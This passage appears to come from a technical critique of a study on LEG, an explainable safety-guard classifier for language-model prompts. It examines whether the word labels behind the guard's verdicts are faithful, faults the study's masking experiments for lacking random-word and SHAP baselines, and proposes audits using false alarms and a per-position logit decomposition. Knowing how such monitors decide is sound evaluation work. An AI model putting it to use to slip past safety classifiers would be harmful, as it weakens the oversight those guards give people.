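The marked words clearly affect verdicts on AEGIS2.0. On WildGuardMix, LEG could still classify most prompts correctly without them, either because the prompts contained other evidence or because the marked words weren't the main cause of its verdicts. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the labels are faithful, but they report no comparison with masking random words or the words that SHAP ranks highest. Without such a comparison, it's hard to tell how much of the drop in performance comes from masking the right words and how much from damaging the text.

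Masking can also change the correct answer. If a prompt asks how to kill someone, hiding "kill" may leave a harmless question, yet a "safe" verdict still counts as an error in the F1 score. Any competent guard would score worse on this test if someone hid the words that made the prompts dangerous, even if its own explanations were poor. False alarms would make a better test. If LEG wrongly flagged the question about a computer process and marked "kill", replacing that word with "stop" would keep the meaning and show whether "kill" had caused the verdict.

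LEG's verdict head offers another check, because its calculation splits exactly by position. If $u$ is the row of $W_p$ for "unsafe" minus the row for "safe", the difference between the two logits is

$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, u^{\top}h_i + \text{constant}.$$

Each term is what one position's final vector contributes to the verdict. An auditor could compare these contributions with the word labels to see whether the two heads rely on the same positions. Because of context mixing, the auditor would still have to replace words in the input to find out which ones produced those contributions.
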